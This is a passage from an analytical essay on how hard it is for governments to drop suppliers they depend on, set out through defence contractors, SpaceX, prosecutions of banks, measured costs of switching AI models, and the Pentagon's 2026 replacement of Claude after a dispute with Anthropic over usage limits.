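An agency that expects to need an exception can also choose not to exclude the firm in the first place. In the same three years, the four Pentagon bodies signed 30 agreements that let contractors keep competing for work in return for ethics programmes, monitors or new managers. GAO also traced 48 contractors that had received Pentagon money after convictions, settlements or civil judgments. In 11 of those cases the department had investigated and decided not to act. GAO did not report whether the department needed any of these firms, and their size is another possible explanation.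 Officials at the logistics agency said they seldom used agreements of this kind because, in a small business, the owner is often the wrongdoer and can't credibly promise reform. A large firm can dismiss the people responsible, so it could get gentler treatment even if it were easy to replace.

### The threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts

In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite firm, held about $22 billion of these contracts. Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025) warned that cancellation would probably derail the space operations of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which expected SpaceX to carry out more than two dozen launches over the next few years. Musk replied that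 SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, which takes astronauts to the International Space Station (quoted in a letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). He withdrew the threat within hours.

Officials then assessed what the government would lose by carrying out the president's threat. On June 9 the government's central purchasing office asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for a "scorecard" giving the value of each SpaceX contract and whether a competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025), described the review as a search for waste. Four people told Reuters, for *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*, that the White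 House wanted to prepare for possible retaliation. Officials concluded that they couldn't cancel most of the contracts, because the Pentagon and NASA depended on them. A few were still under scrutiny in July.

The scorecards are close to the calculation in the previous section, except that the government did the calculation after making the threat. Newspapers then reported the result, so SpaceX learned that its customer had looked for alternatives and mostly failed to find any. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the scorecards. It is also impossible to know whether the president would have carried out the threat if competitors had been available, or whether both sides would have calmed down anyway.

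SpaceX had not broken any rule, and the president was trying to punish an opponent, so the government's dependence on the company blocked an arbitrary penalty. Customers who notice such dependence often try to reduce it. According to Reuters, Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) noted that the European Union had already recommended in March that Europe develop its own satellite services. Such plans take years, so they did not reduce anyone's dependence in the summer of 2025.

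### Banks that prosecutors hesitated to charge

Most customers of a large bank could move their money elsewhere, but governments worry that they might all do so at once and that the bank's losses might spread to its lenders. Banks therefore show that size can make a firm hard for governments to spare, even when competitors offer most of the same services.

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its American arm had failed to guard against money laundering. According to the US Justice Department, at least $881 million in drug money had passed through the bank, some of it from Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and agreed to pay $665 million in civil penalties. Prosecutors filed criminal charges but deferred them for five years while an independent monitor watched the bank, then dropped them.

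The effects of a conviction would have been harder to limit. When a court convicts a bank of money laundering, American law requires the bank's regulator to hold a hearing on whether to revoke its charter. In 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the Justice Department's own money-laundering lawyers had recommended prosecution, but the department's leaders had overruled them because they feared for the financial system. Britain's finance minister had also written to American officials about that danger. The staff was partisan, but its report drew on internal government records.

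In March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some institutions had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, because a criminal charge might harm the national or even the world economy. Two months later, he told a House committee that people had misconstrued the remark, that no bank was too big to jail, and that prosecutors would bring any case they could prove. The two statements are compatible if officials weigh economic damage when they choose between a trial and a settlement, but they give very different impressions of how credible a threat of prosecution was.

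The law professor Brandon Garrett collected about 250 deferred-prosecution and similar agreements for *Too Big to Jail* (2014). They had gone largely to big companies, while the typical convicted company was small. This fits the idea that size brings lighter treatment, but big companies also cooperate more, hire better lawyers and have compliance departments to improve. Stavros Gadinis, in *The SEC and the Financial Industry* (2012), partly addressed this problem by comparing American brokerage firms that had committed similar violations and done similar harm. The large firms and their employees were less likely to end up in court or be banned from the industry, though this could still reflect either regulators' fear of disruption or the firms' better lawyers.

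Scholars also dispute whether prosecutors were right to fear that a conviction would destroy a company. Prosecutors often had in mind the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed around the time of its conviction in 2002. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) used Garrett's data and found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. If that is right, prosecutors greatly overestimated the danger of carrying out their threat. But they also chose which companies to convict, and may have spared those most likely to collapse. Nobody can observe what an indictment would have done to the companies they spared, such as HSBC.

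Later events partly support Markoff. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and JPMorgan and a unit of Citigroup did so in 2015. All of them stayed open. Regulators had made this possible by letting the banks keep their licences and many of their privileges. BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion, and New York's regulator barred it for a year from clearing dollar payments for the parts of its business most involved in the misconduct. Officials could use convictions once they had a way to keep a convicted bank open. Size seems to have protected these banks from closure much more than from fines or a criminal record.

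### What economic size does for an AI developer

"Too big to fail" originally described a firm that a government would rescue from bankruptcy. The phrase entered discussions of AI in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's enormous investments. Sam Altman, the chief executive, soon disowned the idea. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout and pointed out that the country had several other leading developers, which would replace one that failed.

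Sacks's reply distinguishes a company's size from how hard it is to replace. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, but a government that wants a capable model could get one from a competitor. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, agrees that needing AI does not directly mean needing OpenAI, but doubts that the two needs would be so easy to separate in a crisis. OpenAI has deals with chip makers, data-centre builders, large American companies and foreign governments, and its fortunes affect the whole stock market. Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without bringing down much of the industry.

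Leicht argues that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout, because the impression reassures investors and makes politicians think twice before withdrawing their support. The impression works best when nobody mentions it. Friar's remark forced the White House to publicly oppose a rescue, which ended a useful ambiguity. The remark also led critics to treat unrelated proposals, such as support for chip manufacturing, as bailouts in disguise. Leicht concludes that developers who overplay their indispensability endanger the government support that the whole industry relies on.

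Leicht doubts that a rescue was ever likely. Governments saved the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 to protect jobs, and Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and other firms could take over its data centres and staff, though at a loss to investors. Voters dislike AI companies, so a bailout would be politically damaging, and a crash would cast doubt on the claim that AI is strategically vital. These are reasonable arguments about politics in late 2025, but nobody has tested them in a real failure.

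A government that won't rescue a developer may still hesitate to push it into financial trouble. In November 2026 Fortune reported, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equalled about thirteen years of revenue at that rate, although revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. If a regulator suspended its main products for three months, Anthropic could lose most of a quarter's revenue while still having to pay many of its bills.

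Commitments on this scale make a developer more vulnerable to the threat of a suspension, because it can't afford a long interruption. They also increase the harm that a suspension would do to the chip makers, data-centre owners and lenders counting on its payments. A regulator that cares about those firms will find it harder to credibly threaten a suspension, even if every customer could switch to another model the same day. It can still use smaller penalties. The banks paid billions of dollars in fines without collapsing, and a fine that a developer can pay from its revenue would not endanger its suppliers either.

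Aircraft parts change much more slowly than AI models. The Pentagon first bought one type of TransDigm coupling in 1985 and was still buying it in 2017, whereas a competitor may match a leading AI model within months. Being unique could therefore protect an AI developer for much less time than it protected TransDigm, though the developer's size or its customers' habits might protect it for longer. But the rules on overpriced parts changed slowly too. By 2021 auditors had been reporting the problem for 23 years, and Congress had just left a proposal to require cost data from suppliers out of its annual defence bill.

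## Measurements of what it costs to switch AI models

Developers keep retiring old AI models, so their customers often have to switch to new ones. Public code changes from these forced switches, along with experiments and surveys, give rough estimates of four quantities that bargaining theory leaves open: the one-off cost of switching (S), the length of the transition (T), the monthly loss during the transition (w) and the monthly loss afterwards from using a worse replacement (q).

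### What has to change

Suppose the benefits department from the earlier example replaces the model that reads its claims. Its programmers start with the interface, the code that sends requests to the developer's computers. They may need to change only the model name, although the new model can reject a setting that the old one accepted. They then check the prompts, the written instructions sent to the model with every claim. If the model also looks up records or sends letters, it does so through tool calls, structured requests that the department's software carries out. That software has to handle the way the new model writes these requests.

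Switching models makes some stored work useless. If the department fine-tuned the old model, meaning it trained the model further on past claims, it has to repeat that training on the new one. If it searches its files with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, it has to recompute them all when it changes the model that produced them, but not when it changes only the model that writes the answers. *Don't Start Over* (2026) describes the same problem with prompts that consist of learned numbers instead of words, and proposes training a small converter for them.

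The department also needs a test suite, a collection of past claims with known correct answers, to check that the new system works. Its security staff have to approve the supplier. Caseworkers who knew the old model's typical mistakes have to learn the new model's. Having to learn a new model's mistakes was also one of the worries about replacing Claude at the Pentagon.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured the programming part of this work. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes people made to their applications because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired a model, and found 3,933 that concerned models already shut down. The amount of new code depended heavily on how the application used the model.

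| Kind of application | Changes found | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tool calls | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval with embeddings | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

These medians are approximate. Two people checked a sample of the changes in Kim's wider collection and judged that only 62% were real migrations. Among the confirmed migrations, applications that used only prompts needed 7 lines and the other kinds needed between 224 and 411. The line counts also exclude retraining, testing and approval. But the programming looks cheap for a government department, and it is probably getting cheaper, since 43% of the changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author.

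### How well prompts carry over

A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o, unchanged, to other models, including o3, a stronger OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They then adapted the prompts with their own automatic method. They scored each model by the percentage of programming problems it solved at the first attempt.

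| Test | GPT-4o | o3, old prompt | o3, adapted prompt | Llama, old prompt | Llama, adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| MBPP | 79.8 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 65.6 | 73.6 |
| APPS | 12.0 | 32.7 | 36.4 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| xCodeEval | 37.0 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| CodeContests | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Wang and colleagues stress how far the old prompt falls short of the best prompt for the new model, and they consider the problem severe. An overseer deciding whether to drop a supplier needs to compare the new system with the old one instead. A customer who moved to o3 without changing the prompts did better on four of the five tests and lost about two points on the other. A customer who moved to Llama lost 22 points on HumanEval, and adapting the prompt recovered half of them. The choice of model affected scores more than the prompt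 did, both when scores rose and when they fell.

Other experiments found small average effects too. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), 11 models answered 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. A prompt tuned for a different model lowered a model's accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with its ordinary prompt. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, had models solve chess puzzles. Prompts tuned on one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt it in 16.

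Some prompts fail completely on a new model, which the averages don't show. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as possible for one model, then tested the shortened prompts on five others. They usually still worked, but those from one Qwen model, at one setting, failed on every other model.

Companies' own accounts suggest which parts of a prompt need changing when the model changes. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that fills in product details such as colour or screen size. In a test on 128,000 records, reusing the old prompt word for word gave scores between about 75 and 78 out of 100, depending on the model. Rewriting the prompt automatically, still using text alone, added between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Instructions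 about the task carried over well, but rules about the format of the answer often needed rewriting.

Venkataraman and colleagues say that rewriting prompts by hand takes about 60 person-days for each model, compared with 2 days of human oversight with their automatic method. They give the same 60 days for all five models they list, so the figure is probably a rough estimate. Sixty days is also a lot of work for a gain of about a point, and for one of Amazon's models, the experts' prompt did no better than the old one. Accenture, where most of Wang's team worked, and Amazon both sell AI services, and both papers promote a new method, so neither team had much reason to understate how hard migration is without it.

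The most complete account of a live migration is *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). It describes how Verint, an American company, chose a new model for its question-answering system, which handles 5.3 million chats a month. The old model, Claude 3 Haiku, was approaching retirement. Before testing any model's answers, Verint reviewed the candidates internally for bias, data location, licences and cost. Many failed and eleven passed. Two of the eleven, both from OpenAI, could not reliably produce the format that Verint's software expected. Others were too slow or not clearly better than the old model.

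Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and an Amazon model for jobs that involve files. In tests, Qwen answered roughly 6 to 10 more questions correctly per hundred than Claude 3 Haiku had, and it cost less. The old prompt, with a few formatting examples added, worked about as well as any new prompt the team wrote. So q was negative here, because Verint was replacing a small, ageing model. But Verint had started with dozens of possible replacements, and of the five finalists, only Qwen3-32B was available in all the overseas regions it listed.

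### How well agent set-ups carry over

An AI agent runs a model inside what programmers call a harness, which consists of the instructions, the tools, and the software that selects what the model sees at each step. A customer may spend months refining a harness, and would lose that work when switching models if the harness suited only the old one.

Several experiments in 2026 found that a harness tuned for one model also improved the performance of others. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a harness tuned for GPT-5.4 raised the scores of five alternative models or settings by 2.3 to 10.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness tuned for another OpenAI model improved the scores of all six other models tested, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose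 from 70.0% to 73.8% when it used a harness developed with GPT-5.4.

A customer may also depend on the developer's own harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through Claude Code and two harnesses that aren't tied to a single developer. They repeated each run unchanged, which earlier studies had not done. Switching harnesses usually changed about as many results as rerunning the same one, but OpenCode, one of the independent harnesses, scored 8 to 9 points lower with one model and 14 points higher with another.

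*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model, harness and test. OpenAI's model never got its highest score in OpenAI's own harness, while Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three tests. Costs varied more than quality, and the same model could cost several times as much to run in one harness as in another. A customer who stops using a developer's harness will therefore probably keep most of the quality but might pay much more.

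### The mistakes that an average hides

Even a better model gets some things wrong that its predecessor got right. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions, asking each question 50 times to separate real changes from chance. They counted a question as reliably worse if the model's success rate on it had clearly fallen, by at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following detailed instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse.

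The next upgrade lowered that average by 3.9 points, but almost all of the drop disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting errors. A person reading the answers would hardly have noticed these errors, but they might have broken software that expected an exact format.

For the benefits department, an 8% regression could mean that the system starts wrongly rejecting a new group of applicants even as its overall error rate improves. Only a good test suite would reveal this, and most people in Kim's data didn't seem to use one, since fewer than 5% of the changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite. About 8% of the genuine migrations followed a silent failure, where the application hid the error from its users, as when a program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

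Many migrations are therefore cheap partly because nobody checks the result. A hospital or benefits office could not responsibly skip that check, so its costs are likely to be well above Kim's medians.

### How quickly customers move, and where they go

A model's retirement resembles an overseer's shutdown order in that the model stops working on a fixed date, whether or not its users are ready. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after that date. Of these late migrations, 27% came within a month of the shutdown and 55% within three months.

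Kim's dates show how long people took to switch, which could be much longer than they needed, so the dates don't establish that switching takes three months. Only 40% of the genuine late migrations were repairs to something in use. The rest were planned changes or tidying up, and many of the applications may have had no users at the time.

Longer notice greatly reduced the share of changes that came late. When Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice, roughly 80% to 97% of the changes came late, depending on the model. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only about 13% came late. Replacing that service required more rewriting than most, which may also have encouraged people to plan ahead. An overseer can likewise shorten the disruption by announcing an exclusion well in advance, though this gives the supplier longer to lobby against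 it.

Of the migrations that named a destination, 8% went to a different provider. Another 16% added a second provider and kept the first, and most of the rest moved to a newer model from the same company. An overseer that excludes a developer usually excludes its newer models too, so most of Kim's data concern an easier move than the one an overseer would have to make. The 8% figure doesn't prove lock-in, because a customer whose supplier offers a better model under a similar name has little reason to look elsewhere.

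Sales figures show that large buyers can take on a new supplier quickly. Anthropic's revenue could not have grown twelvefold in a year if companies needed years to adopt its models. But revenue figures don't show whether a customer left a competitor, was buying AI for the first time, or now pays both suppliers.

### What companies say about switching

In early 2026, Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications to AI models, commissioned a survey of 542 American executives whose organisations paid at least one AI vendor. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports that 89% believed they could change vendors within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate, and 42% of those said it had gone smoothly. For the other 58%, it had either failed or taken much more effort than they expected.

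Zapier's article advertises its own product as a solution to these problems, so the company had an interest in making migration sound difficult. It also combined failed migrations with those that were merely harder than expected. The difference matters to an overseer, because a company that worked twice as hard as planned has still left its vendor. The answers also don't necessarily contradict each other, since a migration can be unpleasant and still take less than four weeks.

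The same survey asked executives what would happen if their main AI vendor's services ended the next day. About 47% said at least one key function would stop working properly, and another 27% relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. This is one of the few attempts to measure w, the loss during a transition, although it gives no amounts. The executives were also guessing about something most of them had presumably never experienced.

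Surveys give different figures for how many companies use more than one supplier. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) found that 80.4% of organisations in its sample used several models, and 38.4% used at least four. In Zapier's survey, 44% used several vendors to spread their risk. The surveys were about nine months apart, but the more important difference is probably what they counted. *Contested Ground* included any organisation whose tools ran on different models. A firm whose office staff write letters with Microsoft Copilot and whose programmers use Claude has two models, but it may have no replacement ready for either.

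Their sample came from the mailing list of a Harvard institute, and only 0.5% of the people on it responded. People who sign up for news about digital business probably try more AI tools than most, so 80% is likely too high for companies in general. Three of the four researchers work for the consultancy Charles River Associates and have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. The fourth later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

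### Is the market becoming more concentrated?

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether customers will continue to have a choice of suppliers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, examines how the growing scale of AI could concentrate the market. The worry is that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a leading model costs an enormous amount, while answering one more question costs very little. A company with many users also collects more data, which could help it build a better model and attract still more users.

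Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that only the very best model is so expensive, and that others can train an equally good one about six months later for a fraction of the price. They also think user data matters much less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks and reinforces what succeeds. Asoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, pointing out that people don't need to use the same chatbot as their friends and that customers were spreading their business among suppliers.

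The events of 2026 partly support each side. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, so the frontier is about as concentrated as Korinek and Vipra might have feared. But no firm has taken a permanent lead, and Anthropic's growth shows that buyers will buy from a newcomer. Competitors still follow closely behind the leaders, as Goldstein and Salib expected. The market has changed so fast that the survey in *Contested Ground* is now too old to settle much about it.

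The dispute is mainly about prices, quality and innovation over several years, but an overseer needs a replacement for a particular use by a certain date. A six-month wait for competitors to catch up is short enough to prevent a monopoly but long enough to make a threatened suspension very damaging. Three suppliers may be plenty for an office chatbot but too few for classified work if only one of them has a security clearance.

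### Open-weight models as a limit on dependence

A customer can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented computers, so no developer can take it away. In principle, this limits how much a customer can depend on a closed model, because it can always switch to the best open one.

The limit depends on how far behind the open models are. In December 2026 the best of them were Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A customer would probably lose little by moving to an open model for tasks that closed models could already do a year ago, such as sorting letters or summarising claims. But there may be no open model that can do a task that only became possible last month.

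Suppose the benefits department depends on something that only the newest model can do, and an equally good open model will appear in six months. With the department's earlier figures, switching would cost 20 at the start and 10 for each month of waiting, for a total of 80. The department would gain only 60 by carrying out its threat, so a six-month limit on dependence, though useful, is still too long here.

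Open-weight models can also become hard to replace. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen consider the models a security risk and said removing them later would take years.

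That is much longer than most evidence on individual migrations suggests, but it could be right for the economy as a whole. Companies often choose open models so they can fine-tune them, and fine-tuned applications needed the most new code in Kim's data. Thousands of firms would also have to find replacements at the same time, and the chairmen think the United States needs to build more open models of its own. But the warning is a forecast by politicians who want restrictions now, and nobody has yet tried such a removal.

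This kind of dependence gives the developer little leverage over its customers. Moonshot can't demand a higher price from a company that already has a copy of its model, because the copy will keep working. The American government is in a weaker position, because banning the models later would disrupt the companies using them, and those companies would lobby against the ban. The chairmen proposed keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would be much less disruptive before contractors and infrastructure operators come to rely on them.

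### Which parts of the calculation the figures cover

The best data concern S and q. For an ordinary application, S can be a few lines of code, or perhaps two months of one person's work if someone rewrites the prompts by hand. In experiments, q was close to zero or negative when a customer moved to a newer model of similar or greater ability, but q can be large when the only replacement is much weaker. We know much less about T, because Kim's dates mix urgent repairs with jobs that nobody was hurrying to finish. There are hardly any figures for w, only executives' guesses about a bad day. In the benefits example, T and w accounted for 70 of the 107 that a switch would cost, so the best-measured quantities made up the smaller part of the total.

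The figures also come mostly from uses where failure is tolerable. A critical use tends to raise several terms at once. An organisation that can't tolerate mistakes needs a thorough test suite, which raises S, and its approvals take longer, which raises T. Each month without the system does more damage, which raises w. Since the cost of the transition is w multiplied by T, it is a hundred times as high for a use that loses ten times as much per month and takes ten times as long to move.

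Suppose the department uses the same developer's model for a hundred purposes. Moving the claims system to another model would cost 107, and moving each of the other ninety-nine uses, such as drafting emails, would cost 0.1. Dropping the developer completely would therefore cost about 117, nearly all of it for the claims system. But the average cost per use would be only about 1.2, and the typical cost in a survey of uses would be 0.1, so someone who saw only those numbers would think the department could easily leave.

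The department could still credibly threaten to move the other ninety-nine uses, which would cost it only 9.9. How much the threat would worry the developer depends on how much of its profit comes from those uses.

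## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, February to October 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude throughout its classified systems, some of which it was using in an active military conflict. This is one of the few real cases that show how long a critical user takes to leave an AI supplier. The Pentagon had threatened to leave, Anthropic had refused to give in, and two lawsuits then made much of the correspondence public. The case is a fairly good test of the theory, but an untidy one, because the Pentagon wanted fewer safety limits rather than more and its leaders were also angry.

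### Two limits and two threats

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the Northern District of California, the federal trial court that heard one of the lawsuits, describes how Anthropic became established in those agencies. Officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In March 2025 Anthropic gave national-security users their own models, called Claude Gov, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By early 2026, as Defense One reported, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

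Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

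On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits.

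These threats rest on opposite assumptions about whether the military depends on Claude. Excluding Anthropic makes sense if the military can manage without Claude, or soon will be able to, but compelling the company makes sense only if the military can't, since Hegseth would have had to declare Anthropic essential to national security. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, thought the contradiction showed that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

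Threatening both exclusion and compulsion makes more sense as a bargaining move. A developer that thinks it is irreplaceable can dismiss a threat of exclusion but has more reason to fear compulsion, so a department that isn't sure how badly it needs a supplier might make both threats. However, the supplier can infer from the threat of compulsion that the department has doubts about excluding it. Anthropic could already have guessed this from a senior official's complaint to Axios about how painful it would be to disentangle Claude.

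Compulsion would also have worked better for existing models than for later ones. For the military, the two limits existed only in the contract, so the government could in principle have overridden them for the copies it already had, but it would still have needed Anthropic's researchers to develop later models. Hegseth eventually chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

Losing only the Pentagon's business would have cost Anthropic $200 million over two years, a small sum for the company. Hegseth's threat put much more revenue at risk because it extended to the Pentagon's contractors and to other agencies. Anthropic later told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It still refused on February 26. Perhaps it valued the two limits that highly, or perhaps it expected a court to block the harshest measures, a reason to doubt the threat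 that was unrelated to how hard Claude was to replace.

### The six-month phase-out

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. "We don't need it," he wrote, but he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, though the company was to keep serving the department for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by about September 1.

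The phase-out is the clearest evidence in the dispute that the military depended on Claude. Officials said the danger was too urgent for them to hear Anthropic's side before acting, yet they planned to keep using Claude for six months. Anthropic pointed out that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude while banning other contractors from using it, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The simplest explanation for the delay is that the military still needed Claude.

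A phase-out also greatly reduces the loss from excluding a supplier. The benefits department in the earlier example would lose 107 by dropping its supplier, including 70 from seven months without a working system. If the old model runs until the new one is ready, the department loses only 37. The gain from dropping the supplier also falls, from 60 to about 47, because the wrongful rejections continue for another seven months. But the gain now exceeds the loss, so the department's threat to drop its supplier becomes credible.

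This works only if the supplier keeps serving a customer that has just dismissed it. A supplier that stopped service on the first day would bring back the full cost of the transition, and the president's warning addressed that possibility. Anthropic had offered several times, starting before the deadline, to help the department move to another vendor. A company that cared only about winning the dispute would have left the department unsure whether it would help with the handover.

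Even the exclusion may have been partly a bargaining tactic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials might well have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public, but they never did, and the removal went ahead.

### Days for civilian agencies, months for the military

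Civilian agencies began dropping Claude almost at once. On February 27, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The government's personnel office also blocked Claude, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On March 2, the health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model so it could continue a contract for the Food and Drug Administration.

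The speed suggests that few of these agencies had built anything critical around Claude, but leaving may still have caused problems. Trade associations told the court of "workflows thrown into disarray" and said their members had no clear guidance on how the rules applied to products containing work done with Claude. The cut-off was also brief, because on March 26 Lin suspended the orders while the case continued, which allowed civilian agencies to use Claude again. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep using it.

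The military took far longer. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals and combatant commanders were calling small defence AI companies. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven, the data-analysis system that Palantir runs for the military, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

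The BBC, by contrast, reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The version from its Spanish-language service, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), says the department had been using Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence. A Russian-language summary, hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), adds that the BBC's sources included former military personnel and contractors. They said Claude was still being actively used to analyse data the week before, apparently in Maven.

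Michael had an interest in making the move look quick, and a contractor may know only a small part of a large system. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had the replacement working by summer and some users stayed on the old model. Moving the most important system off Claude took perhaps four or five months by Michael's account and about seven by the BBC's. Both figures fit the forecast of three months or longer that Defense One's sources gave in February.

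The full removal took about seven months, ending about five weeks after the 180-day deadline. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Seven months is an imperfect measure of how long the military needed, because nobody had to hurry at first, with six months allowed and Claude still running. In an emergency, the department might have moved faster and accepted more mistakes.

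For the same reason, the case gives no figure for w, the monthly loss during a transition. It reveals little about the quality gap either. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster, but he was defending his own decision. Another official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from those systems, such as the ability to build agents or connect an inbox, so the comparison mostly reflects the limits of the government's software.

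### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Interim decision | Suspended on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
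| Ruling | August 27, unlawful | September 25, lawful by 2 votes to 1 |

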